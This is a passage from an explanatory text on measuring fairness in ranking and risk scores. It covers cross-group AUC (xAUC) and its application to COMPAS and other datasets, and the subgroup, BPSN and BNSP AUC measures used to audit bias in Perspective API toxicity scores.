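The same problem affects many comparisons of performance between groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, studied models that predict the exact probability of an outcome given their inputs. They considered several ways groups might differ, including in their inputs, how common the outcome is, and how the inputs relate to the outcome. These optimal models were not guaranteed to perform equally across groups in any of these settings. When a model is optimal for every group, the remaining differences in performance come from differences in the distribution of risk, as in the example of the borrowers.

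Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual one. The auditor weights members of the whole population to match the group being examined on some variable, such as the score itself, and then compares performance in the weighted population with the group's actual performance. For the second group of borrowers, the auditor would weight the population until half had a score of 0.4 and half 0.6. If the scores are exact, the weighted AUC is 0.60, the same as the group's own, and the narrow spread of scores accounts for the whole gap. If the group's own AUC were only 0.55, the remaining 0.05 of the gap would need another explanation.

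They tried this on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. In predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, differences in the inputs explained a fair part of the differences in performance. In predicting who had public health insurance, differences in the inputs generally did not. Adding race or ethnicity as an input improved those insurance predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other inputs were related to coverage differently in different groups. In the simulations, the AUC showed the same general pattern as the other measures.

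Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. Matching on inputs can make a badly fitted model look fine. Matching on the score amounts to testing whether people with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome, and a crude score can pass that test while treating people unfairly. The lender with the poor credit files would also pass it. The analysis also assumes that the data represent the population and that accurate prediction is the right goal.

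Auditors still use the simple gap, which is the highest group's AUC minus the lowest. Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026) made it their main fairness measure in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, because it needs no fixed threshold and because disease rates can differ between groups. They tested conventional models and simulated quantum ones on photographs of skin lesions, grouped by skin type, and on chest X-rays, grouped by age. In the X-rays, fluid around the lungs was present in 28.5% of patients aged 40 or under and 45.6% of those over 60. This difference is a good reason to prefer the AUC gap to comparing how many patients the model flags in each group. But the disease may also be easier to recognise at some ages than at others, and auditors cannot tell from the gap alone whether that or a fault in the model is the cause.

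LinkedIn's engineers have also designed an AUC test but have not deployed it. It flags any group whose AUC falls below the overall AUC by more than a set tolerance. This could cause false alarms, because the overall AUC includes pairs of people from different groups. The eight loan applicants have an overall AUC of 0.8125, while each group has an AUC of 0.75. With a tolerance of 0.05, the test would flag both groups, even though the score ranks applicants equally well within each group.

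Franco and colleagues also guard against gaps that shrink because the model gets worse for the group it ranked most accurately. A model that assigned scores at random would have no gap. They count a change to a model as an improvement only if the gap shrinks and the overall AUC falls by no more than 0.02. Several of the versions with the smallest gaps failed this test. Because the test uses overall AUC, a version could pass even if one group's AUC had fallen by more than 0.02.

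## Ranking accuracy between groups: the xAUC

A measure of ranking accuracy can detect a uniform penalty on one group only if it compares people from different groups. Kallus and Zhou proposed such a measure in 2019, the cross-group AUC or *xAUC*:

xAUC(a,b) = Pr(S₊ᵃ > S₋ᵇ) + ½ · Pr(S₊ᵃ = S₋ᵇ)

Here S₊ᵃ is the score of a random positive from group a and S₋ᵇ is the score of a random negative from group b. The first argument is the positive's group, so xAUC(b,a) is the chance that a random positive from b outscores a random negative from a. The *xAUC gap* is xAUC(a,b) minus xAUC(b,a).

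For the eight loan applicants, halving group b's scores has these effects:

| | Original scores | Group b's scores halved |
|---|---|---|
| AUC(a) | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| AUC(b) | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| xAUC(a,b) | 3/4 | 1 |
| xAUC(b,a) | 1 | 1/2 |
| xAUC gap | −1/4 | 1/2 |

Halving changes the scores from slightly favoring group b to strongly favoring group a. If the lender subtracted 1,000 points instead, xAUC(a,b) would be 1 and xAUC(b,a) would be 0.

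When a high score helps people, a positive gap means that group a benefits in at least one of two ways. Its deserving members may correctly outrank undeserving members of group b, or its undeserving members may wrongly outrank deserving members of group b. When a high score harms people, a positive gap disadvantages group a.

### A ROC curve for two groups

The *cross-group ROC curve* plots one group's true positive rate against the other group's false positive rate at the same threshold. The xAUC is the area under this curve. Kallus and Zhou note that the law often requires users to apply the same threshold to everyone, because it restricts treating protected groups differently.

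The sixteen job applicants from the hiring example give two such curves. The curve for Group B's positives and Group A's negatives starts by moving right along the bottom of the plot, because the falling threshold first passes the bad applicant from Group A who scored 0.70. It then rises to three quarters as the threshold passes 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, moves right three times, and makes its last step up at 0.10. The four columns under the curve have heights of 0, 3/4, 3/4 and 3/4, so the area is 9/16.

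The other curve, for Group A's positives and Group B's negatives, rises to 3/4 before it moves right. Its columns have heights of 3/4, 1, 1 and 1, so its area is 15/16. The two curves differ most at the strict thresholds a selective employer would use, which the two areas alone would not show.

A score that ranks all positives above all negatives has an xAUC of 1 in both directions, and a random score has 0.5 in both. Even when the overall AUC is above 0.5, one of the two xAUCs can fall below 0.5 if a positive from one group usually ranks below a negative from the other.

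### Normally distributed scores

If the scores in each of the four cells (two groups, two outcomes) follow a normal distribution, the xAUC has a simple formula. Subtract the score of a random negative in b from that of a random positive in a. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, its mean is the difference between their means, and its variance is the sum of their variances. The positive outranks the negative when the difference is above zero, so

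xAUC(a,b) = Φ( (μ₊ᵃ − μ₋ᵇ) / √(σ₊ᵃ² + σ₋ᵇ²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a cell, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. (One of the paper's appendices prints the subtraction the wrong way round, which would give the chance of a wrong order.)

Suppose all four standard deviations are 0.2, so the square root is about 0.283. In group a, the mean score is 0.7 for positives and 0.5 for negatives. In group b, it is 0.5 for positives and 0.3 for negatives.

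| Positive from | Negative from | Difference in means | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| b | b | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| a | b | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| b | a | 0 | 0.50 |

The score ranks equally well within each group. Between groups, it almost always ranks a's positives above b's negatives, but it ranks b's positives above a's negatives no more often than chance.

When the standard deviations are equal, the sign of the gap depends only on which group's two means have the higher sum, here 1.2 against 0.8. Adding 0.2 to every score in group b would remove the gap and make all four figures 0.76. In *Towards Fair Predictions*, Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) derived a similar result for predictions of how soon a patient will have an event. In their model, raising one group's predicted risk improves ranking between the groups in one direction, worsens it in the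 other, and leaves accuracy within each group unchanged.

Kallus and Zhou show that a gap can also arise when the groups have identical mean scores within each outcome. Suppose positives in both groups have a mean of 0.7 and negatives 0.5. Let the standard deviation be 0.1 for group a's positives and group b's negatives, and 0.3 for b's positives and a's negatives. Both within-group AUCs are then 0.74, but xAUC(a,b) is 0.92 and xAUC(b,a) is 0.68. Comparing average scores would miss this gap, which arises because b's positives and a's negatives are widely spread and overlap a great deal.

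### How the overall AUC hides a gap

The overall AUC is a weighted average of the within-group and cross-group figures. To see why, draw a random positive and a random negative from the whole population. The positive comes from group a with probability pₐ, which is group a's share of all positives, and the negative comes from group a with probability qₐ, its share of all negatives. The draws are independent, so the chance of each combination of groups is a product of two shares:

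AUC = pₐqₐ · AUC(a) + pₐq_b · xAUC(a,b) + p_bqₐ · xAUC(b,a) + p_bq_b · AUC(b)

For the loan applicants, every share is one half, so each term has a weight of one quarter. With the original scores, the weighted sum is (3/4 + 3/4 + 1 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.8125, which matches the overall AUC found earlier by counting pairs.

Pairs that involve a small group get little weight in the overall AUC, so a developer who watches only the overall AUC can overlook serious misranking of that group. In the example above with normal scores, b's positives have only an even chance of outranking a's negatives. Suppose group b supplies a tenth of the positives and a tenth of the negatives. The two cross-group terms then have weights of 0.09 each, and the overall AUC is 0.75. Raising group b's scores to remove the gap would increase it only to 0.76.

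Unequal base rates also make the weights uneven. Wang and colleagues point out that if patients in one group tend to survive longer, there are few pairs in which the patient from that group has the earlier event. A model can therefore rank those pairs badly and still score well overall.

### The COMPAS data again

Kallus and Zhou tried the measure on the Broward County data at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. They trained a logistic regression, a standard model that converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, instead of auditing COMPAS's own scores, because those take only ten values and they wanted a finer scale. The data covered 6,167 people and had 402 input variables, including information on age and prior arrests. They fitted the model to 70% of the people and tested it on the remaining 30%, and repeated this over 50 random splits.

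A positive here is someone who did not reoffend within two years, so a high score helps the person. (The paper describes the negatives as violent reoffenders in some places and simply as reoffenders in others.)

Within each group, the model was slightly more accurate for black defendants, with an AUC of 0.737 compared with 0.701 for white defendants. Between groups, it was less accurate for black non-reoffenders. It correctly ranked a black non-reoffender above a white reoffender in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 81.3% for a white non-reoffender and a black reoffender. The standard errors were about 0.02, far smaller than the gap of 0.21.

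Kallus and Zhou call black non-reoffenders "nearly indistinguishable" from white reoffenders, which is a little strong for a figure of 0.604, since true indistinguishability would be 0.5. But the gap is large, and calibration and within-group AUC would not have revealed it, although together they can reveal a uniform penalty on one group. The score was well calibrated in both groups, and comparing within-group AUCs would have suggested that it served black defendants slightly better.

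Counting reoffenders as positives and reversing the scores to match turns 0.604 into the xAUC with white positives and black negatives, and the gap changes sign. The gap still means the same thing, because a high score now harms the person who receives it.

### Three more datasets

The same analysis covered three other datasets that fairness researchers often use. In the Framingham heart study, a positive is someone who develops coronary heart disease within ten years, and a high score may help by leading to preventive care. In the German credit data, a positive is a borrower who does not default. In the Adult census data, a positive is someone who earns more than $50,000. The table gives the figures for logistic regression.

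| Data (people) | First group, second group | Within-group AUCs | xAUC(first, second) | xAUC(second, first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,167) | black, white | 0.737, 0.701 | 0.604 | 0.813 |
| Framingham (4,658) | men, women | 0.768, 0.768 | 0.795 | 0.737 |
| German credit (1,000) | under 25, 25 and over | 0.726, 0.788 | 0.708 | 0.802 |
| Adult (30,162) | black, white | 0.923, 0.898 | 0.865 | 0.944 |

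Framingham illustrates this most clearly because the two within-group AUCs are identical to three decimal places. Yet men who developed heart disease outranked healthy women more often than women who developed it outranked healthy men. If a clinic offered preventive care in order of score, women who needed it would wait behind men who did not more often than the reverse.

In the Adult data, as in the COMPAS data, the model ranks black people slightly more accurately among themselves but puts them at a disadvantage against white people. The xAUC gap is smaller, about 0.08 compared with 0.21 for COMPAS, but the ratio between the rates of wrong order is slightly worse. Black high earners ranked below white low earners in 13.5% of pairs, while white high earners ranked below black low earners in only 5.6%, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. When a score is very accurate overall, these rates can show a disparity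 more clearly than the difference between two xAUCs near 1.

Kallus and Zhou describe the gaps as largest for COMPAS and Adult. The gap they report for German credit, 0.094, is larger than Adult's but much less certain. The German data include only 1,000 people, with 300 in each test set, and the standard errors of the two xAUCs are 0.048 and 0.031.

Kallus and Zhou tested whether the gaps were a side effect of using a model that estimates probabilities instead of one built to rank. They trained RankBoost, an algorithm that learns directly from pairs of one positive and one negative, and converted its output to probabilities. The gap grew slightly on COMPAS (0.599 against 0.827) and Framingham (0.822 against 0.761), and shrank slightly on German credit (0.714 against 0.788) and Adult (0.875 against 0.941). They suggest that the gaps do not depend on the type of model. Two types are weak evidence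 for such a general claim, but the decomposition gives a reason to expect something like it. Correcting a pair raises the overall AUC by the same amount whichever block the pair is in, so maximizing the overall AUC does not favor spreading mistakes evenly.

### From the average to individual cases

The xAUC is an average, and the score may rank some people much less accurately than others. Kallus and Zhou therefore also calculate a *conditional xAUC* for each person, which is how often the score correctly orders that person against people in the other group with the opposite outcome. Averaging the conditional xAUC over everyone with the same group and outcome gives the xAUC.

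In the hiring example, the good applicants from Group B who scored 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55 each outrank three of the four bad applicants from Group A, and the one who scored 0.10 outranks none. The average share outranked is 9/16, but four of the seven misranked pairs involve the applicant who scored 0.10. If the mistakes are grouped by Group A's bad applicants instead, four involve the one who scored 0.70, who outranks all four good applicants from Group B. The other three each outrank only one.

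On the COMPAS data, this method found 15 white reoffenders whom the model had ranked above nearly all black non-reoffenders. Kallus and Zhou suggest that an analyst could review these records by hand to see what the model had missed. The mistakes in the other direction, in which black reoffenders outranked white non-reoffenders, included fewer extreme cases.

### Benefits that rise with the score

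Kallus and Zhou also interpret the xAUC in economic terms. If people receive a benefit that increases with their score, such as a lower interest rate or more hours of support, xAUC(a,b) is the chance that a random positive from group a receives more of the benefit than a random negative from group b. The auditor does not need to know the formula for the benefit, because any strictly increasing formula preserves the order of the scores. This interpretation is therefore suited to uses where analysis at a single threshold is least informative.

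They state the result for any benefit that is monotonic in the score, which would include a yes-or-no decision, but the result fails for such decisions. In the hiring example with a threshold of 0.5, a good applicant gets an interview and a bad one from the other group does not in 9 of 16 pairs, whichever group the good applicant belongs to. The xAUC gap of 6/16 therefore has no matching gap in who gets interviewed at that threshold, as defenders of threshold audits would expect.

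The reading also leaves out the size of the benefit. A borrower who scores 0.51 against another's 0.50 counts as much as one who scores 0.99 against 0.01, even if the first difference is worth pennies a month and the second thousands of dollars a year. To measure financial harm, an auditor would need the actual prices.

### Whether fairness needed another metric

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) published the reviews of Kallus and Zhou's paper. One reviewer found the paper careful but came away without "a clear idea of what I should do with xAUC". The field already had many fairness metrics, so the reviewer thought anyone proposing a new one should show why it was better. The reviewer added that the best possible predictor could have a large xAUC gap, and that a score that consistently overestimated one group's risk could have none.

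The reviewer quoted Kallus and Zhou as replying that there were no metrics "specifically for disparate impacts of continuous risk probability scores", but pointed to an existing one. Skeem and Lowenkamp had fitted a curve for each group relating the score to the chance of the outcome, and treated a significant difference in slope or intercept as bias. The American Psychological Association had recommended this approach for personnel tests since at least 2003. Flores and colleagues found no bias when they applied it to COMPAS in their rebuttal to ProPublica, and the reviewer asked which result to believe.

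On the narrow question of whether such metrics already existed, the reviewer was right. But the two results are compatible. The curves test whether people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in both groups. The xAUC starts from people whose outcomes are known and asks who ranked above whom. A small example shows that passing the first test does not guarantee equality on the second, even when the groups have the same base rate:

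| Group | Score | Borrowers | Borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 12 | 6 |
| Second | 0.25 | 8 | 2 |
| Second | 1.00 | 4 | 4 |

Half of each group repays, and every score equals the true share of repayers, so the score is perfectly calibrated. All six repayers in the first group outrank all six defaulters in the second, who have a score of 0.25, so the xAUC is 1. In the other direction it is 0.67, because only four of the second group's six repayers outrank the first group's defaulters. The other two rank below every defaulter in the first group because their files resemble those of people who default, and a calibration check would not reveal them.

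Calibration curves can also show a difference between groups that the xAUC does not. Suppose a score has only two values, high and low, and in both groups 80% of positives and 20% of negatives score high. Both xAUCs are 0.80. But if half of the first group is positive and only a fifth of the second, a high score means an 80% chance of being positive in the first group and a 50% chance in the second.

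Neither measure can replace the other. The area chair, whose decision NeurIPS published with the reviews, observed that Kallus and Zhou never called the xAUC superior, only a source of context that would otherwise be hard to see. A second reviewer argued strongly for acceptance because the measure clarified the COMPAS debate and extended the established idea of comparing people with the same true outcome. That reviewer thought it unreasonable to demand a rule for when to give up accuracy to reduce a gap, since the answer depends on context and on politics and philosophy more than on machine learning.

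The first reviewer's practical complaint is harder to dismiss, because the xAUC gap in the example with 24 borrowers would be the same whether or not the lender could collect better information about the second group. A gap between within-group AUCs has the same limitation. Kallus and Zhou present the xAUC as a diagnostic measure and are hesitant about adjusting scores to equalize it. They also warn that calling a gap unfair requires a further assumption when base rates differ.

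*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) instead tries to repair comparisons of within-group AUCs. According to the paper, each group's AUC gives the most weight to thresholds where that group's own scores lie, so two groups' AUCs average over different thresholds. The paper suggests using the same weights for both groups, preferably taken from the decision policy itself. If the policy is a single threshold, this means comparing the true positive rate minus the false positive rate in each group. This ties the comparison to real decisions, but it still measures only how well the score separates positives from negatives within each group. On ProPublica's figures, this difference is almost equal for black defendants (0.27) and white defendants (0.29), although the false positive rate is nearly twice as high for black defendants.

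### More than two groups

Later researchers have tried to reduce the gap as well as measure it. *FairPOT* (2025) defines a score as fair if the absolute value of the gap is below a chosen tolerance. This definition is convenient for an algorithm, but it discards the gap's sign, which shows which group the score favors.

*Towards Fair Predictions* extends the xAUC to the timing of events such as death. The extended measure compares pairs of patients in which one has the event before the other, and the model should give that patient the higher risk. A pair can include a patient whom doctors stopped following, as long as it is clear who had the event first. The test data came from 7,874 residents of a Minnesota county, all aged 50 or over. Wang and colleagues shifted two blood measurements for every woman so that these inputs would partly reveal a patient's sex. All four models, including one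 that did not have sex as an input, ranked a man and a woman correctly more often when the man died first. Because the measurements were altered, the result shows what the measure can detect but is not an audit of a real tool.

The number of figures grows with the square of the number of groups, so four groups have 16, of which four are within groups and 12 are between them. One option is to report only the lowest, which identifies the kind of pair ranked least accurately. In August 2026, Wang, Hong and colleagues proposed a single figure for each group instead, in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*. This *group-level AUC* is the share of correctly ordered pairs among all pairs of a positive and a negative in which at least one person belongs to the group.

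They applied it to a test set of 166,088 patients scored with PREVENT, an equation that American doctors can use to predict heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Within-group AUCs were almost the same for Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients, at 0.781 and 0.777, but the group-level figures were 0.710 and 0.785. The version based on the timing of events reversed the order, giving 0.841 for Hispanic patients and 0.775 for non-Hispanic patients. Asian patients likewise had the lowest group-level figure of the three named racial groups on one version and the highest on the other. Wang and colleagues describe the two patterns as "related but not identical", which understates the disagreement.

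The single figure also doesn't show the direction of the mistakes. With only two groups, every cross-group pair counts towards both groups' figures, so the figures can differ only because of the pairs within each group. In the loan example with group b's scores halved, the score orders 9 of 12 relevant pairs correctly for each group, so the two group-level AUCs are equal. Yet every repayer from group a outranks every defaulter from group b, while only half the pairs of a repayer from group b and a defaulter from group a are in the right order.

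## Comparing one group with everyone else: the measures built for toxicity scores

Comparing every group with every other group becomes impractical when there are dozens of them. Researchers at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had this problem with Perspective API, a free service that scores how toxic an online comment is, from 0 to 1. They wanted to check about 50 identity terms, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "deaf". Comparing each term with every other would have produced about 2,500 figures, so they compared each group with everyone else instead.

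A positive here is a toxic comment, meaning one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make people leave a discussion. A high score usually harms the writer, because a website may hide or delete the comment. Each group is the set of comments that mention a particular identity, whoever wrote them.

Early models gave high scores to many harmless comments. In slides hosted by Data Council, the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" has a toxicity score of 0.82. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

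### Pinned AUC

Dixon and colleagues used an invented model to show why within-group AUCs can miss this fault. The model gives higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". The within-group AUC is 0.93 for all three words. The AUC for all comments together is only 0.79, which shows that there is a problem but not which word causes it.

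Their solution was the *pinned AUC*. The auditor mixes a sample of comments containing the term with an equal-sized sample of all comments, then calculates the AUC of the mixture. This gives 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words.

They then tested a remedy by adding 4,620 extracts from Wikipedia articles to the 127,820 training comments. The extracts, which they assumed to be harmless, contained the terms most over-represented in toxic comments. The total difference between the terms' pinned AUCs and the overall AUC fell by 36%, while the AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed.

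The same team warned in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) that the measure can hide bias when groups have different proportions of toxic comments. This can happen because pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs, two within groups and two between them, and the weights depend on how many comments in each group are toxic.

The normally distributed scores from the previous section show how misleading the result can be. Let group a be the comments that mention some identity, and group b the rest. Group a's scores are 0.2 too high, so a toxic comment from b outscores a harmless one from a only half the time. Suppose half of group b's comments are toxic and the mixture contains equal numbers of comments from a and b.

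| Share of group a that is toxic | Pinned AUC, scores 0.2 too high | Pinned AUC, shift removed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.76 |

When 80% of group a's comments are toxic, the biased score has a higher pinned AUC than the corrected one. Even at 50%, the bias lowers the pinned AUC by only 0.02, because the shift also makes group a's toxic comments easier to tell from group b's harmless ones, which nearly offsets its losses on other pairs.

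Dixon and colleagues had avoided the first problem by testing on sentences built from templates, where half the sentences for each term were toxic. Real comments are less balanced. In a collection Jigsaw released later, 28% of comments mentioning homosexual people were toxic, compared with 14% of those mentioning women.

### Three AUCs and two equality gaps

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) replaced the pinned AUC with five measures for each group. Comments that mention the group are the *subgroup*, and all other comments are the *background*.

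- The *subgroup AUC* is the within-group AUC. A low value means that the model cannot tell toxic comments about the group from harmless ones.
- The *BPSN AUC* (background positive, subgroup negative) is the chance that a toxic background comment outscores a harmless subgroup comment. A low value points to false positives, so websites are likely to remove harmless comments about the group.
- The *BNSP AUC* (background negative, subgroup positive) is the chance that a toxic subgroup comment outscores a harmless background comment. A low value points to false negatives, so abuse that mentions the group is likely to stay up.
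- The *positive average equality gap* is the chance that a toxic subgroup comment outscores a toxic background comment, minus one half.
- The *negative average equality gap* is the same for harmless comments.

The equality gaps run from −0.5 to 0.5, and a value above zero means the subgroup tends to score higher than background comments with the same label. (One of the paper's definitions gives the opposite sign, but its tables follow the convention used here.) The positive gap is also the area between the diagonal and a curve that plots one group's true positive rate against the other's as the threshold moves. The gap is zero if the two rates are equal at every threshold, but it can also be zero if the curve crosses the diagonal, because the areas above and below can cancel.

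In the notation of the previous section, the BPSN AUC of group g is xAUC(rest, g) and its BNSP AUC is xAUC(g, rest). With only two groups, these are the two familiar xAUCs, and choosing the other group as the subgroup just swaps them. The hiring tool with sixteen applicants gives these figures:

| | Group A as subgroup | Group B as subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 13/16 | 13/16 |
| BPSN AUC | 9/16 | 15/16 |
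| BNSP AUC | 15/16 | 9/16 |
| Positive equality gap | 5/16 | −5/16 |
| Negative equality gap | 5/16 | −5/16 |

Group A's low BPSN AUC favors it in hiring, but in toxicity scoring the same figure would mean that the model was too harsh on comments about Group A. With three or more groups, the background combines several groups, so a change in one group's scores can change another group's figures.

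### The rest, or the whole population

Some similar measures compare a group with the whole population, including the group itself. Kallus and Zhou define a *balanced xAUC*, which compares one group's positives with everyone's negatives, or everyone's positives with one group's negatives. Narasimhan and colleagues require the first version to be equal across groups and call this condition *marginal equal opportunity*. They suggest it for cases where a full set of pairwise figures would be too fine-grained to estimate reliably or impossible to equalize. The name "BNSP AUC fairness" can mislead, because Vogel and colleagues use it for a condition that uses the negatives of the whole population, including the group's own.

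The difference matters when the group is large. If qₐ is group a's share of all negatives, comparing its positives with everyone's negatives gives

qₐ · AUC(a) + (1 − qₐ) · xAUC(a, rest)

so the within-group AUC can mask a poor cross-group figure. In Kallus and Zhou's model of the COMPAS data, for example, the xAUC gap of 0.21 shrinks to 0.08 with the balanced figures, which are 0.698 for black non-reoffenders and 0.781 for white ones. Given the model's within-group and cross-group AUCs, these figures imply that about 70% of the reoffenders in the data were black, so most of the comparisons for a black non-reoffender were with reoffenders of the same race.

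Comparing all non-reoffenders with one group's reoffenders gives a larger difference, with an AUC of 0.766 for black reoffenders and 0.641 for white ones. Kallus and Zhou infer that the disparity comes more from scoring white reoffenders too low than from misranking non-reoffenders. The racial mix does not explain this result, because any other mix with the same four underlying AUCs would keep the first difference below 0.10 and the second above 0.11.

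The choice makes little difference for toxicity scores because most groups are small. Jigsaw's raters labelled 450,000 comments for identity, and fewer than 11,000 of them mentioned homosexual people.

### Simulated biases

Borkan and colleagues simulated seven kinds of bias to find out which measures detect each. The background has well-separated toxic and harmless comments throughout.

| Subgroup's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive gap | Negative gap |
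|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too high | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much too high | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Much too high, mostly toxic comments | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Much too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Toxic and harmless close together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| Widely spread, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Widely spread, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

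Only the equality gaps clearly detect the small shift, because a single threshold can still separate toxic from harmless comments almost perfectly in both groups. But the gaps don't reflect the size of a shift well. They rise only from 0.42 for the small shift to 0.50, their maximum, for the large one, while the share of harmless subgroup comments misranked against toxic background comments grows from 1% to 24%. The third row has the same values as the second even though its subgroup contains far more toxic comments, so these measures avoid the pinned AUC's main fault.

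When the model separates the subgroup's toxic and harmless comments poorly, the toxic ones score too low and the harmless ones too high, so the two gaps have opposite signs. The subgroup AUC falls, but both cross-group AUCs remain at 0.99.

None of the five measures detects that a subgroup's scores are more widely spread than the background's if toxic and harmless comments don't overlap in score. Suppose the background's toxic comments all score close to 0.70 and its harmless ones close to 0.30. In the subgroup, toxic scores are spread evenly from 0.52 to 0.88 and harmless ones from 0.12 to 0.48. All three AUCs are 1 and both gaps are zero. Yet a website with a threshold of 0.60 would make no mistakes on the background and miss 22% of the subgroup's toxic comments. Borkan and colleagues recommend more sensitive measures where such a spread matters.

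### The Perspective API experiments

Borkan and colleagues then compared the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, whose builders had added harmless text to the training data, as Dixon and colleagues proposed. The first test set had 77,000 synthetic sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am a ⟨identity⟩ person, ask me anything".

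| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative gap, version 1 | Negative gap, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

The subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for all six terms in both versions, so comparing within-group accuracy would have shown almost no difference. For "homosexual" in version 1, the subgroup AUC was 0.98 but the BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence containing the word scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more than half the time.

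In version 6, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" rose to 0.91, but the negative equality gap fell only from 0.50 to 0.45. Harmless sentences with the word now scored lower than most toxic ones, but they still scored higher than other harmless sentences about 95% of the time.

The second test set had 1.8 million real comments. Crowd workers had labelled all of them for toxicity and 450,000 of them for the identities mentioned. The AUCs were lower than on the templates and varied more between groups. Among comments of under 100 characters, version 1 gave harmless comments about homosexual people nearly the same scores as toxic ones. Version 6, whose new training text was mostly short, did better on short comments, but the results for comments of all lengths changed much less. The scores did not improve for short comments about black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless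 examples.

These results depend on the crowd workers' judgement of what is toxic, and the workers may share the prejudices the test is meant to find. This is partly why Borkan and colleagues included the templates, whose labels are reliable by construction.

### Moderation audits in 2025 and 2026

Perspective became the standard tool for toxicity research. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw will end the service after 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

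The 2019 figures are for two old models, and Jigsaw has since retrained the service without numbering every version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. This could reflect a general fall in scores, which changes which prompts are labelled toxic at a fixed threshold but need not change any AUC. Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers will still be able to calculate these measures from them.

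Researchers still use the pinned AUC, even though its inventors criticized it. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) lists a version of it alongside its replacements. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used it to evaluate moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw with about five million queries. They balanced hateful and harmless texts within each group, so the measure no longer depends on the mix of labels, but opposite errors can still cancel out.

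They also reported error rates, which revealed faults that the AUC alone would not have shown. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech written by a language model, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83. But it missed 75% of the hateful texts while flagging only 1% of the harmless ones, which suggests that the threshold was much too high for this material. Google's service instead flagged too many harmless texts about some groups. It labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic, although only half of the 400 were.

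More recent work uses a mix of methods. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) reports subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs, but averages each over all groups, so the averages do not show which group a model serves badly. *DriftGuard* (2026) tracks identity-related content over time to decide when a toxicity model needs updating. In November, *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) returned to error rates for short-video moderation, where a model uses images, sound and text to make a single decision to flag or pass a clip. It counts only statistically significant gaps between groups as findings.

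### When a shift misorders nothing

Suppose harmless comments about one religion score 0.4, other harmless comments score 0.1 and all toxic comments score 0.8. All three AUCs are 1, but the negative equality gap is 0.5. A website that deletes everything above 0.6 makes no mistakes. Borkan and colleagues accept that some uses can tolerate such a shift. They treat differences in the AUCs as likely evidence of harmful bias, but an equality gap on its own as only possible evidence.

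Other websites could do harm with the same score. A site with a deletion threshold of 0.3 would delete every harmless comment about that religion and no other harmless comment. A site that displays comments from least to most toxic would put them below all the other harmless ones, where fewer people would read them. Dixon and colleagues point out that who is disadvantaged also depends on the moderation procedure. If moderators check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments about the religion appear sooner and other commenters wait longer. If moderators publish comments in batches, the shift may not affect anyone.

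Perfect separation is also rare outside artificial test sets. When the scores of toxic and harmless comments overlap, a shift usually misorders some pairs, so an equality gap on simple sentences can be an early warning. In the template test, "black" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99 or more in both versions, and only the equality gaps suggested a problem. On real comments, Borkan and colleagues found that black people were among the groups with the strongest bias towards toxicity in their scores.

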